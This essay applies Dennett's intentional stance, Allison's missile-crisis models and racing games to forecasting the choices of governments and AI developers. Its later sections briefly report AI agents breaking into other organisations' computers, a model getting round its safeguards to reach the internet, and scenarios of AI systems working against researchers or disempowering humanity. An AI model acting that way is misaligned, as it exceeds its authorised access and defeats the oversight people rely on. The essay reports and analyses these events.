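Most official climate reports remain conditional. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected 2.8°C of warming this century if governments continue their current policies, and 2.3 to 2.5°C if they carry out all their pledges. It did not say how likely governments are to carry out those pledges. The EDHEC Climate Institute's *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* (2025) says that climate scenarios still "almost never" have probabilities attached. This is especially frustrating for investors, because an asset's price should reflect an average of everything that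 might happen to it, weighted by probability.

On balance, later practice supports Schneider's view that experts should say how likely the scenarios are. Readers misused a scenario that had no probability attached, and people who price assets or carbon need one to do their work. But experts still give governments separate projections for separate policies, which is closer to Dessai and Hulme's view. This doesn't show that the long-range probabilities are accurate, since nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet.

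Forecasters of existential risk from AI have less data than Raftery did. He had about fifty years of figures for most countries, whereas governments have only just begun to regulate advanced AI, and a handful of companies make many of the important decisions. Forecasters can't learn much from past trends about whether those governments and companies will keep their promises, so they have to consider what each wants and believes.

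## Predicting people and organisations from their beliefs and aims

If a friend is hungry and believes there is soup in the fridge, you can expect her to open the fridge without knowing anything about her brain. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, calls this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. ("Intentional" here describes states of mind that are about something, as a belief can be about soup, and doesn't mean "on purpose".) We use it so constantly that we rarely notice, and it is the obvious way to forecast choices.

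### Three stances

Dennett contrasts the intentional stance with two other methods. From the physical stance, you predict what a thing will do from its materials and the laws of physics, as a cook does when she expects a pot left on the stove to burn. From the design stance, you ignore the materials and assume that the thing will work as designed. You can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at the dial, whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The design stance stops working if the clock breaks or, in Dennett's example, if somebody pumps it full of liquid helium, and you then have to go back to physics.

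The intentional stance is a procedure with four steps:

1. Treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants in the light of those beliefs.

To work out what people believe, we start by assuming that they know the truths that matter to them and that they have had a chance to learn. If a man watched somebody load a gun and then says he didn't know it was loaded, we need a very good explanation before we believe him. People also have false beliefs, but these usually come from true ones. For example, someone may believe a rumour because he heard it from a clever friend who has never lied to him.

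To work out what a person wants, you first assume she wants survival, comfort, food and the absence of pain, along with whatever she thinks will help her get them. A strange or self-destructive desire needs a special explanation, such as a false belief. What people say they want is also evidence, but Dennett points out that saying it can change what they want. Someone who has told everyone exactly what she wants has a new reason to pursue it, because she wants to keep her word.

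### What the Martians miss

Dennett imagines Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict everything we do by tracking particles, without thinking of us as having beliefs. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, they can predict exactly how his fingers will move. But they miss a real pattern, which is that the order would have had the same effect on the market if he had placed it in any of countless other ways, or if somebody else had placed it.

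One of the Martians then competes with a human to predict what will happen after Mrs Gardner answers the telephone. Both watch her ask her husband whether he is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, then tell him to pick up a bottle of wine and drive carefully. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating every turn of the journey, including a near-collision five miles away, so the human's success looks like magic to him.

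This is a good answer to the objection from human choice, because we can predict Mr Gardner only because he makes choices for reasons. He makes dozens of choices on the way home, such as which shop to visit and when to brake, and he hasn't made any of them when his wife puts down the phone. They hardly affect the forecast, because he makes all of them in order to get home with the wine. If the police close a road, he will take another. If he instead tossed a coin at each of ten junctions, and only one sequence of turns led home, he would arrive with a probability of 1 in 1,024.

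The forecast could still fail, since the boss might cancel or the shop might be shut. If the wine, the boss and the timing each had an independent 90% chance of going to plan, the whole prediction would have about a 73% chance of coming true, which is fairly high for a prediction that depends on several free choices.

### Close calls, new aims and new options

The method works less well when the reasons are nearly balanced. Suppose a forecaster estimates how much better one option looks to a minister than the other, and the errors in these estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. Economists call this a random utility model.

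| Estimated gap between the options | Probability that the minister takes the better-looking one |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 98% |
| 10 points | 84% |
| 2 points | 58% |

The forecaster knows the minister equally well in all three cases, but predicts badly in the last one because the minister is close to indifferent. A small consideration the forecaster has overlooked could therefore change the decision.

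A forecaster who can't predict exactly what someone will do can usually still rule out most of the options. A chess player typically has many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are reasonable. Dennett admits that nobody can predict exactly what a stock trader will buy and sell from her beliefs and aims, but you may still be very confident that she won't buy shares in utilities today. A rough forecast is often enough for existential risk, because whether a president launches a nuclear attack matters far more than how he words a refusal.

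People's aims can change, or somebody with different aims can take over. An analyst who understood why Leonid Brezhnev sent tanks into Czechoslovakia in 1968 would have been wrong to expect Mikhail Gorbachev to do the same in Eastern Europe in 1989. Options can also change while aims stay the same. A demographer in the 1950s who knew exactly how many children couples wanted would still have had to revise her forecast of births when the contraceptive pill came on sale in 1960. Popper's argument about future knowledge still applies to options that nobody has thought of yet.

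### Organisations as believers

People also use the intentional stance on groups. Tollefsen (2015) gives examples from everyday speech, such as the remark that Google intends to develop an automated car. Philosophers usually treat such remarks as metaphors, or as shorthand for what certain people at Google intend. Tollefsen (2002), in *Collective intentionality and the social sciences*, rejects both readings and argues that some groups literally are intentional agents.

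Her argument relies on interpretationism, the view that being an agent with beliefs is just a matter of being interpretable as one. It goes roughly like this:

1. If we can reliably make sense of a thing's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, then it has beliefs and desires.
2. We can do this with some organisations.
3. So some organisations have beliefs and desires.

*Interpreting Organizations* argues that organisations have a "rational point of view" from which they deliberate and for which they are responsible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* presents another argument based on responsibility. When people sue a tobacco company, they seem to presuppose that the company itself knew or intended something, so it is awkward to call that knowledge or intention a fiction.

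A forecaster needs only premise 2. Many people will object to premise 1, since a company has no inner life, but she does not have to settle that dispute. The sentence "the central bank believes inflation will fall" can help her predict interest rates whether or not it is literally true.

She does need to know whether she could do just as well by asking the members what they think. The political theorists Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that she often could not. Their main evidence is the discursive dilemma, which *Redundant Group Agency* (Moen, 2019) explains before criticising their view. Suppose a three-member war cabinet is deciding whether to retaliate for a cyberattack. It will do so only if it accepts both claim *p*, that a certain country was behind the attack, and claim *q*, that retaliating would deter further attacks.

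| | *p* | *q* | *p* and *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the majority accepts *p*, accepts *q* and rejects "*p* and *q*". The cabinet can't act on all three votes. If it votes only on the premises and accepts what follows, it will retaliate, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. If it votes only on the conclusion, it won't retaliate, but it will have no settled view about which premise is false. The members could also talk it over and change their votes until the results are consistent.

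So a forecaster who secretly polled the members on whether to retaliate would expect peace, and she would be wrong if the cabinet votes on premises. She needs to know the voting procedure as well as the members' views. How often this matters depends on how opinions are spread. If each member has a 50% chance of accepting each premise, and all these judgments are independent, then 6 of the 64 equally likely combinations of views produce the dilemma, or about 9%.

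A stranger case, which Moen borrows from List and Franz Dietrich, can arise when a group divides the premises among specialists. Suppose an intelligence service decides whether enemy missiles are coming, and a general staff decides whether the country should launch its own if they are. The intelligence officers believe missiles are coming but think it would still be wrong to launch. The generals think the country should launch if missiles are coming, but believe none are. Everybody in both groups opposes launching, but if the government accepts each group's answer to its own question and draws the conclusion, it will launch.

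### When members vote with an eye on the result

Moen doubts that any of this justifies treating groups as agents, because members who care about the result have a reason to lie about the premises. In the war cabinet, Ben believes the country was behind the attack, but he doesn't want to retaliate. If he sees that honest votes will lead to retaliation, he can vote against *p*. Then *p* fails by two votes to one, and the cabinet does nothing. An outsider who expected the cabinet to believe what the evidence supports would be baffled.

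Moen's example is a political party whose members all know that greenhouse gases cause global warming. Most of them don't want the party to support cutting emissions, so they vote to deny the science. We have to look at the individual members to understand this vote, and Moen concludes that the group agent is redundant. List and Pettit had already seen that strategic voting could be a problem. They suggested that groups could encourage people to care about giving honest reasons, perhaps because colleagues would admire them for it. Moen thinks this works only in an idealised world.

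Moen is right that you can't trust a group's official beliefs when its members vote strategically. But forecasters mostly want to know what the group will do, and lies about the premises often make that easier to predict. In his example, the party opposes emissions cuts, as most of its members wanted. Honest votes would have led to the same policy, because the majority also rejects the claim that global warming would be a reason to cut emissions, so the lie only makes that result more secure. And once Ben lies, polling the members of the war cabinet gives the right forecast after all. So before relying on a group's stated reasons, a forecaster should find out whether its members care more about the reasons or the result.

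### Three models of the missile crisis

Political scientists had a similar argument about governments. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, complained that nearly everyone explained foreign policy by treating each state as one rational person. He called this Model I and proposed two others. In Model II, a government is a collection of large organisations following their routines. In Model III, it is a group of officials who want different things and bargain over what to do.

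He explained the difference with a chess game that you can watch only on a screen. You would assume that one player is moving the white pieces to win. After several games, you might suspect that separate organisations control the pieces and move them by fixed routines. Or you might suspect that several players are haggling over every move, and that one of them just gave up a knight to make his own rook more important.

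In Dennett's terms, Model I applies the intentional stance to the state, and Model III applies it to the officials. Model II is closer to the design stance, because you expect each organisation to follow its procedures, as you expect an alarm clock to ring at the time it is set for.

On 19 September 1962, the American intelligence agencies formally concluded that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, mainly because doing so would be too risky for the Soviets and unlike anything they had done before. The director of the CIA, John McCone, disagreed. The Soviets were installing anti-aircraft missiles on the island, and he reasoned that they wouldn't go to that expense unless they had something important to hide. McCone was right, but both forecasts treated the Soviet government as a single mind with its own beliefs and aims. That approach alone couldn't settle which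 forecast was better, because each depended on how much risk the forecaster thought Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would accept.

Allison needed Model III to explain why McCone's view didn't prevail. In his account, President Kennedy was publicly denying that Cuba had offensive missiles as congressional elections approached. McCone was on his honeymoon on the Riviera, and his deputy was reluctant to pass his telegrams on outside the agency. Officials were also afraid of losing a spy plane, so they routed flights away from western Cuba, where the missiles turned out to be. Soviet routine then helped reveal the missiles when an American intelligence officer noticed that crews had laid out anti-aircraft sites near San Cristóbal in the pattern they used around missile bases at home.

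On 16 October, the day Kennedy learned about the missiles, a forecaster using Model I could have been confident that he would respond forcefully. He had warned in public that offensive missiles would raise the gravest issues, which gave him a strong reason not to let them pass. But an air strike, an invasion and a blockade would all have been forceful, and the forecaster would have found it hard to predict which he would choose by asking what was best for the United States.

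Kennedy's first preference was an air strike. According to Allison, he moved towards a blockade partly because of who supported each option. The advisers he trusted most argued for the blockade: his brother Robert, the defence secretary Robert McNamara and the speechwriter Theodore Sorensen. The military chiefs wanted something much bigger. Anyone who knew who the president was close to could have improved on the Model I forecast.

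Organisational routine mattered as well. Kennedy wanted a small strike on the missiles alone, but the Air Force said it couldn't promise one and prepared a major attack, so he thought the option was closed. The following week, civilian experts found that a limited strike would have been feasible. A forecaster who had listed the options by what American aircraft could do would therefore have had a different list from Kennedy's.

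The table gives a rough guide to when each model should predict best. The guide is a judgement based on cases like this one, not a finding of Allison's.

| Model | What the forecaster studies | What it should predict best |
|---|---|---|
| I: one rational actor | The state's interests, commitments and options | Whether the state will act, when one course is much better for nearly everyone in charge |
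| II: organisational routines | Manuals, standing plans, what was done last time | How and when it will act, especially at short notice |
| III: bargaining among officials | Who wants what, and whom the leader trusts | Which of several defensible options will win |

Models II and III need inside information, which outsiders often get only decades later, when the archives open. Until then, treating the state as a single decision-maker may be the best they can do. Allison was also mostly explaining past events, and in hindsight you can find a routine or a rivalry behind almost any decision. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Bernstein reviews the 1999 edition of the book that grew out of this work and contends that it neither explains the crisis nor resolves some of the original conceptual problems.

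### The logic of the situation

Popper thought nobody could predict the course of history, but he had a method for understanding what people do, which he called situational analysis. In his example, Richard, a pedestrian hurrying to catch a train, has to cross a busy road. To explain his path, you describe the parked cars, the traffic, the rules of the road, his aim and what he can see, and then assume he does what is appropriate in that situation. You don't need his life story, because anybody in a hurry would take much the same path.

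Popper called this assumption the rationality principle. He thought it was strictly speaking false, because people sometimes act foolishly, and nearly empty, because almost all the information is in the description of the situation. He kept it because when an explanation fails, you usually learn more by asking what you got wrong about the situation than by deciding the person was irrational.

Popper's approach is very like the intentional stance, but it focuses more on the post than on the person holding it. That makes it useful for long-range forecasts. Nobody knows who will be president of the United States in 2045, but we can say a good deal about what any president would know and want during a nuclear alert. Who is in office matters less as the situation leaves fewer sensible choices.

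Situational analysis also does better than treating a society as one mind when nobody wanted the result. Popper pointed out that a man who wants to buy a house doesn't want house prices to rise, but he helps push them up by entering the market. Asking what the town was trying to achieve wouldn't explain the rise. Similarly, none of the depositors in Merton's bank run wanted the bank to fail.

### Objections to the stance as a predictor

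The most common objection is that people aren't rational. Dennett agrees that nobody is perfectly rational, and says we should start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downwards as needed. He also admits that when people deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe, and the method gives no clear prediction.

A forecast of what a leader will do should allow for the chance that he misjudges the risks. Sherman Kent, who ran the office that drafted the mistaken estimate of September 1962, later argued that his analysts had been right about the risks and that Khrushchev had blundered by taking them. That is a poor defence of the forecast, because leaders do blunder and the analysts could have allowed for it. Suppose there was an 80% chance that Khrushchev would judge the danger correctly and a 20% chance that he would misjudge it.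 Suppose also that he was 5% likely to send missiles to Cuba in the first case and 70% likely in the second. The forecast should then have been 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 18%, rather than the 5% an analyst would have given by assuming that he would judge the danger correctly.

People also object that you can always make up suitable aims once you know what somebody did. Dennett raises this objection to his own view, using the lectern in his lecture hall as an example. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational lectern would then stay put, as this one does. He replies that these beliefs and desires, unlike those of Mrs Gardner's husband, didn't help us predict anything new, because we already knew the lectern wouldn't move and chose them to fit.

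That test is fair, and many accounts of what states want would have trouble passing it. Allison describes how two Soviet specialists at the RAND Corporation, Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, explained the missiles in Cuba by checking each possible Soviet aim against the details. For example, they rejected the idea that Khrushchev was merely testing American resolve, because he was also installing a larger type of missile that cost more and was easier to see. Their careful work shows that not every aim fits every action, but they already knew what the Soviet Union had done. To count as a forecast, an account of somebody's aims has to come before the behaviour and rule something out. It also has to do better than predicting that they will do what they did last time, which is enough to predict what the lectern will do.

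A harder objection is about situations that nobody has faced before. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* is an online summary of Dennett's chapter for people interested in AI alignment. One reader replied that even if an AI system has behaved like a rational agent in every situation we have observed, none of those situations involved human extinction. The reader asked why we should expect the pattern to continue in one that does. Another participant answered that the forecaster needs a model close enough to the real causes of the behaviour to work in new conditions, and agreed that the intentional stance alone doesn't supply one.

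We have a better idea of the causes when we predict what people will do. Dennett imagines an American secretary of state announcing that he is a paid Soviet agent. Nothing like it has ever happened, but we can predict dozens of the consequences. The president would meet the cabinet and suspend him, there would be investigations and a news conference, and furious people would write to the newspapers. The event would be new, but everyone would respond to it for familiar reasons. Similarly, no leader had faced a nuclear crisis like the one in 1962, but Kennedy and Khrushchev had wanted to stay alive long before it began.

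Forecasts become less reliable as fewer of the familiar reasons for acting apply. A dictator who expects to die within days whatever he does has lost the usual motive for restraint, and we have seen few people in that position with nuclear weapons. With an AI system, we may know what it does in tests without knowing whether it has anything like a settled aim. In both cases, a forecaster should move her probability estimate further from 0 or 100%.

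### Whether a society is an agent

Dennett argues in *Real Patterns* (1991) that a pattern is real if it lets you describe the data more briefly than by listing every item, even if the description contains some errors. This is a reply to some critics who would say that talk of what a state or company "wants" describes nothing real, so we shouldn't expect it to predict anything.

Suppose a string of 1,000 ones and zeros alternates except in 20 places. Listing every digit takes 1,000 bits. Stating that the digits alternate takes only a few bits, and listing the exceptions takes about 200 more, since it takes about 10 bits to identify one place among 1,000. The alternation is a real feature of the string, even though it has exceptions. If the string continued in the same way, you could use the alternation to predict the next digit and would usually be right.

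By this standard, "the Soviet government wants to keep control of Eastern Europe" described a real pattern for about forty years. It summed up a huge number of decisions by thousands of officials, most of whom no foreign analyst could have named. The reply answers the claim that group aims are never real. It doesn't show that every group has such a pattern, or that a pattern will last, since the Soviet one ended under Gorbachev.

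Humanity as a whole probably doesn't behave like a rational agent that wants to survive. If you treat it as one, you will predict that it never builds anything likely to kill it, and that countries will always agree to control dangerous weapons when doing so would make them all safer. The nuclear arms race is strong evidence against these predictions. At the peak in the mid-1980s, the world had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads, though hardly anyone would have chosen that total.

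To predict whether humanity will avoid a catastrophe, forecasters have to ask which governments and organisations could cause one, what each wants, what each expects the others to do, and whether their separate choices could together produce an outcome that none of them intended. Almost everyone wants to avoid a catastrophe, but forecasters shouldn't infer from this that humanity will.

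## Predicting the choices of AI developers and governments

Only a few companies can build the most capable AI systems, so a forecaster can study each one as an agent with beliefs and aims. Anthropic is a convenient place to start because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has published long essays about what he believes and wants. In October 2026, the company also had to describe its business and risks to American regulators before selling shares to the public.

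### One developer's beliefs and aims

According to KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in a filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its models might develop too fast for it to put adequate safeguards in place. But Amodei thinks careful developers can make these risks very small. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He concludes that Anthropic should build AI carefully, while Nielsen concludes from the same premise that p(doom) is a bad concept.

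Lawfare quotes Anthropic describing its strategy as "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI "is coming regardless", it is better to have developers who care about safety among the leaders. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. Amodei also thinks rivals copy good behaviour. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He believes this works best for the company in front, so Anthropic's concern for safety gives it one more reason to want the lead.

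Companies have a reason to sound responsible, so these statements are weak evidence of what Anthropic wants. The statements also vary with the audience. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety when it addressed investors. Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. Amodei says Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a several-month lead by doing so.

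Other commitments limit what Anthropic can do. It has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel, so it needs its revenue to keep growing. Investors who dislike a delay can sell their shares, but they can't outvote the founders, who together control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters.

To turn this into probabilities, a forecaster needs options that people can check afterwards. Suppose Anthropic "races" in 2027 if it never delays training or releasing a leading model by a month or more for safety reasons. It is "cautious" if it makes at least one such delay, and it "halts" if it stops training such models and doesn't resume for at least a year.

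Anthropic looks very unlikely to halt AI development. Amodei calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A forecaster might give a 5% chance that the company's leaders come to believe this during a year with an alarming incident, and a 40% chance that they then act on it, which gives a 2% chance of a halt. The odds between racing and caution are closer to even, and they depend on events outside the company.

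| Situation in 2027 | Probability | Races | Is cautious | Halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarming incident and no new rules | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Alarming incident, but no new rules | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| Binding rules for all leading developers | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Overall | 1.00 | 0.395 | 0.5765 | 0.0285 |

These figures are rough judgements, and another forecaster could reasonably choose others. But the table shows which judgements matter. If she raised the probability of binding rules to 0.5 and lowered those of the other two situations to 0.2 and 0.3, the probability of a race would fall from about 40% to 25%, and that of a halt would roughly double to about 6%.

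Amodei's view on one technical question, how long a slowdown would have to last to make the risk very small, could change the forecast more than any of this. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks it would take many years, not a year or two (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If Amodei came to share Lifland's estimate, he could keep all his present aims and still choose a very different course.

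### Why fear of extinction doesn't prevent a race

A simple game shows how competition can lead AI companies to risk human extinction even though hardly anybody who works at them wants it. Two developers each choose whether to wait for better safeguards or race ahead. The first number in each cell is the developer's payoff, and the second is its rival's.

| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
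| Developer waits | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Developer races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is another Prisoner's Dilemma. A developer gets 4 by racing and 3 by waiting if its rival waits, and 1 by racing and 0 by waiting if its rival races. Both developers therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had waited.

These payoffs can already include a strong fear of extinction. Suppose each developer counts extinction as a loss of 100, and each one that races adds 1 percentage point to the risk. A developer that races alone loses 1 from the added risk but takes business worth 2 from its rival, so it gains 1 overall. The rival loses 2 in business and 1 from the added risk, for a total of 3. If both race, neither gains business from the other, and the extra 2 points of risk lower each developer's payoff from 3 to 1. If ten developers reasoned this way, they would add 10 points of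 risk, though each would have preferred that nobody raced.

Now suppose outsiders can detect and penalise a lone racer, cutting its payoff from 4 to 2. The developers are then trackers, like the companies that would rather slow down together than win alone. The outcome is stable if both wait or both race, and a developer should wait if *q*, the probability that its rival waits, is above 1/2.

Detection is never certain in practice. If outsiders have probability *d* of catching a developer that races alone, that developer's expected payoff is 4 − 2*d*. A developer should then wait only if *q*, the probability it assigns to its rival waiting, is above 1/(2*d*). With a 60% chance of detection, it needs to be more than 83% confident that its rival will wait, and with a 50% chance or less, no amount of confidence is enough.

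At present *d* may be quite low. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anybody outside Anthropic could know that it had delayed a training run, since they never saw the original date. Amodei wants the law to require every leading developer to give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have, which would help. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, though thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given the evaluators everything that "employee-like access" promised.

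Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed a richer game in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a skill level and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The fastest team wins, and the safety level it chose determines the probability of disaster. They found that the danger can rise with the number of teams and with how much each team would hate to see another win. It can also rise when the teams know more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is barely ahead has to cut safety to stay there. This suggests that inspectors should tell the public whether a company is keeping its safety promises, but not exactly how good its unreleased models are.

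### Forecasts of choice inside arguments about AI

Several well-known arguments about existential risk from AI include forecasts of what developers and governments will choose. To estimate the risk that power-seeking AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith assigned probabilities to six premises in 2021. He gave 80% to the premise that, if people can build highly capable AI systems that plan and act, they will have strong incentives to build and deploy them. He gave 40% to the premise that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that people would still find attractive to deploy. Multiplying all six gave him about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%.

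Because the credences multiply, a reader who thought 40% was more realistic than 80% for the premise about incentives would halve the original total, to about 2.6%. Carlsmith's 80% is his credence that the incentives will be strong, not a forecast that developers will act on them. A law or a public scandal might keep a developer from deploying a very profitable system.

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from four ways humanity might survive AI, and humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The science needed to build very powerful AI may prove too hard. Humanity may ban research into it. Powerful systems may have goals that don't lead them to destroy us, or we may reliably detect and disable those with goals that would.

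Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles to a ban. Most people don't agree that AI is an existential threat, governments and companies want its benefits, and anyone who stops alone leaves rivals still creating the risk. A ban could still come about if people were convinced by careful argument or by AI systems themselves, or if accidents frightened everyone at once. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if an AI system clearly caused it, and if developers couldn't have avoided it by adjusting the system. The largest accidents are also the least likely to happen.

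They then calculate p(doom) for some imaginary people, without endorsing any of them. In the table below, the chance of a ban is conditional on the science not being too hard. The last column, a further calculation from their figures, gives the risk if a ban were impossible.

| Imaginary person | Chance of a ban | P(doom) | P(doom) if a ban were impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10% | 66% | 73% |
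| Believer in bans | 30% | 48% | 68% |
| Believer in alignment | 20% | 22% | 27% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 6% | 12.5% |

Cappelen and colleagues are considering humanity's survival over the next few thousand years, so a ban on AI development counts only if it lasts that long. A company's six-week pause or a government's ten-year moratorium would not be enough. Their argument also implies that if accidents lead to bans, a safety measure that prevents a moderate accident in 2030 could remove humanity's best chance of a ban before a worse one in 2040.

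In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi asks whether people will decide humanity's future at all. He cites the rise of farming as a warning. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could feed more of them, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although nobody had chosen this for humanity. Assadi thinks competition could decide the long-run future in the same way unless a world government restrains it, states learn to coordinate very well, or defence becomes so much easier than attack that communities can safely ignore their rivals.

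He explains how to estimate the probability but doesn't argue for a particular number. Suppose you assign a 50% chance to a world government, a 40% chance to strong coordination if there isn't one, and a 20% chance to a strong defensive advantage if there is neither. The probability that all three are missing is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 24%. If competition always wins when they are missing, the probability that humanity fails to choose its future is at least 24%. Dismissing this possibility requires high confidence that at least one of the three will exist.

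Competition has never controlled everything, though. As Assadi points out, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though it is generally safer and the restrictions probably make their economies less competitive. AI might also make it easier for people to choose something other than what competition favors, since AI systems whose goals never drifted could enforce an agreement indefinitely.

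*AI 2027* makes much more specific assumptions. A single American company stays a few months ahead of its rivals, and China steals one of its models. When researchers find signs that the company's newest system is working against them, a small committee of executives and officials decides whether to keep using it, and the scenario's two endings follow from that decision. A self-assessment in February 2026 found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the other predictions for that year were on track. This is encouraging for the scenario's technical forecasts, but it is little evidence about how well the scenario predicts the choices of executives and presidents, because the hardest decisions in the story come in 2027.

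### Testing the racing game on 2026

In 2026 developers and governments made enough difficult decisions to test the first version of the game, in which racing is always the better choice. The first test came in February, when Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. It said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The game implies this choice, because the old promise could have obliged the company to wait while its rivals raced.

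The game predicted developers' choices poorly in the summer. AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got into other organisations' computers, and in August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. Anthropic soon paused some of its own, as Nolan reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). In September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models after one of them got round its safeguards and reached the internet. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably kept to its authorised tasks in tests.

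People in the industry also began to ask for a slower pace. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed slower development within nine hours. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked for tools to pace development. President Trump refused to slow AI development. At the end of September he said that he would never "stifle" AI, and he and the heads of six technology companies signed a legally unenforceable accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

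On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. The company would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the state of the art before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. He proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone, as The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders called for common standards so that companies that take longer over safety don't lose out to faster ones, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

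| Decision in 2026 | Does it fit the racing game? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic weakens its promise to pause | Yes |
| OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training | No |
| OpenAI shelves a planned release | No |
| The president refuses to slow AI down | Yes |
| Companies sign a voluntary accord | Not a clear test, since signing costs little |
| Anthropic delays pre-training and adopts a 14-day wait | No, though both steps are small |
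| Anthropic and OpenAI ask for rules that bind everyone | Yes |

The last row fits because each developer in the game gets 3 if both wait and only 1 if both race. Each would race if left to itself, but would prefer that someone make both wait.

### What the game left out

The game treats the danger from racing as shared by everyone. But when a company's AI agent breaks into somebody else's computers, the company itself faces lawsuits, worried customers and official investigations. Suppose these consequences lower a racer's payoff by another 1.5 until it fixes the fault. Racing then changes its payoff by 2 − 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so it should wait even if its rival races. After the fix, racing raises its payoff again. A forecaster who had included these consequences would have expected pauses that start after an incident and last for weeks, which is roughly what happened.

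Self-interest may also explain part of the delay in pre-training. In its October filing, Anthropic told investors that it had delayed pre-training a new model for more than a month to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. It said such delays could cost it revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). A company that cared only about winning would also want to stop rivals from stealing its work.

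But explaining everything this way would be too cynical. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay he announced in November, and Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. It also adopted the 14-day wait without its rivals committing to the same. Five weeks earlier, thezvi had concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not pace its development on its own. He was wrong, though not by much given how little the company gave up.

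Lifland's modelling suggests that the six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, mainly because the company's other research continues. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait as AI took over more of the research, he expects the full automation of AI research to come about two weeks later. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares the offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

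All this suggests a more accurate account of what these companies want and believe. They want to stay near the front without causing a catastrophe or getting the blame for one. They believe that a delay of a few weeks does them little harm, but that they could lose their position in a long one. They don't trust rivals to slow down unless a rule forces them to. A company like this would drop a promise that might oblige it to stop alone. It would pause briefly after incidents and lobby for rules that bind everyone, but it would not halt development.

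Anyone can devise aims that fit a company's actions after seeing them, which was the problem with Dennett's lectern, but in this case some evidence of the aims was available beforehand. Anthropic had already called its strategy a bet on powerful AI coming regardless. In a 2024 interview that Cappelen and colleagues quote, Amodei said that industries will accept short-term losses when they understand there is an emergency, but that AI had not yet produced one. A forecaster who believed him could have predicted that he would call for restraint once something alarming had happened.

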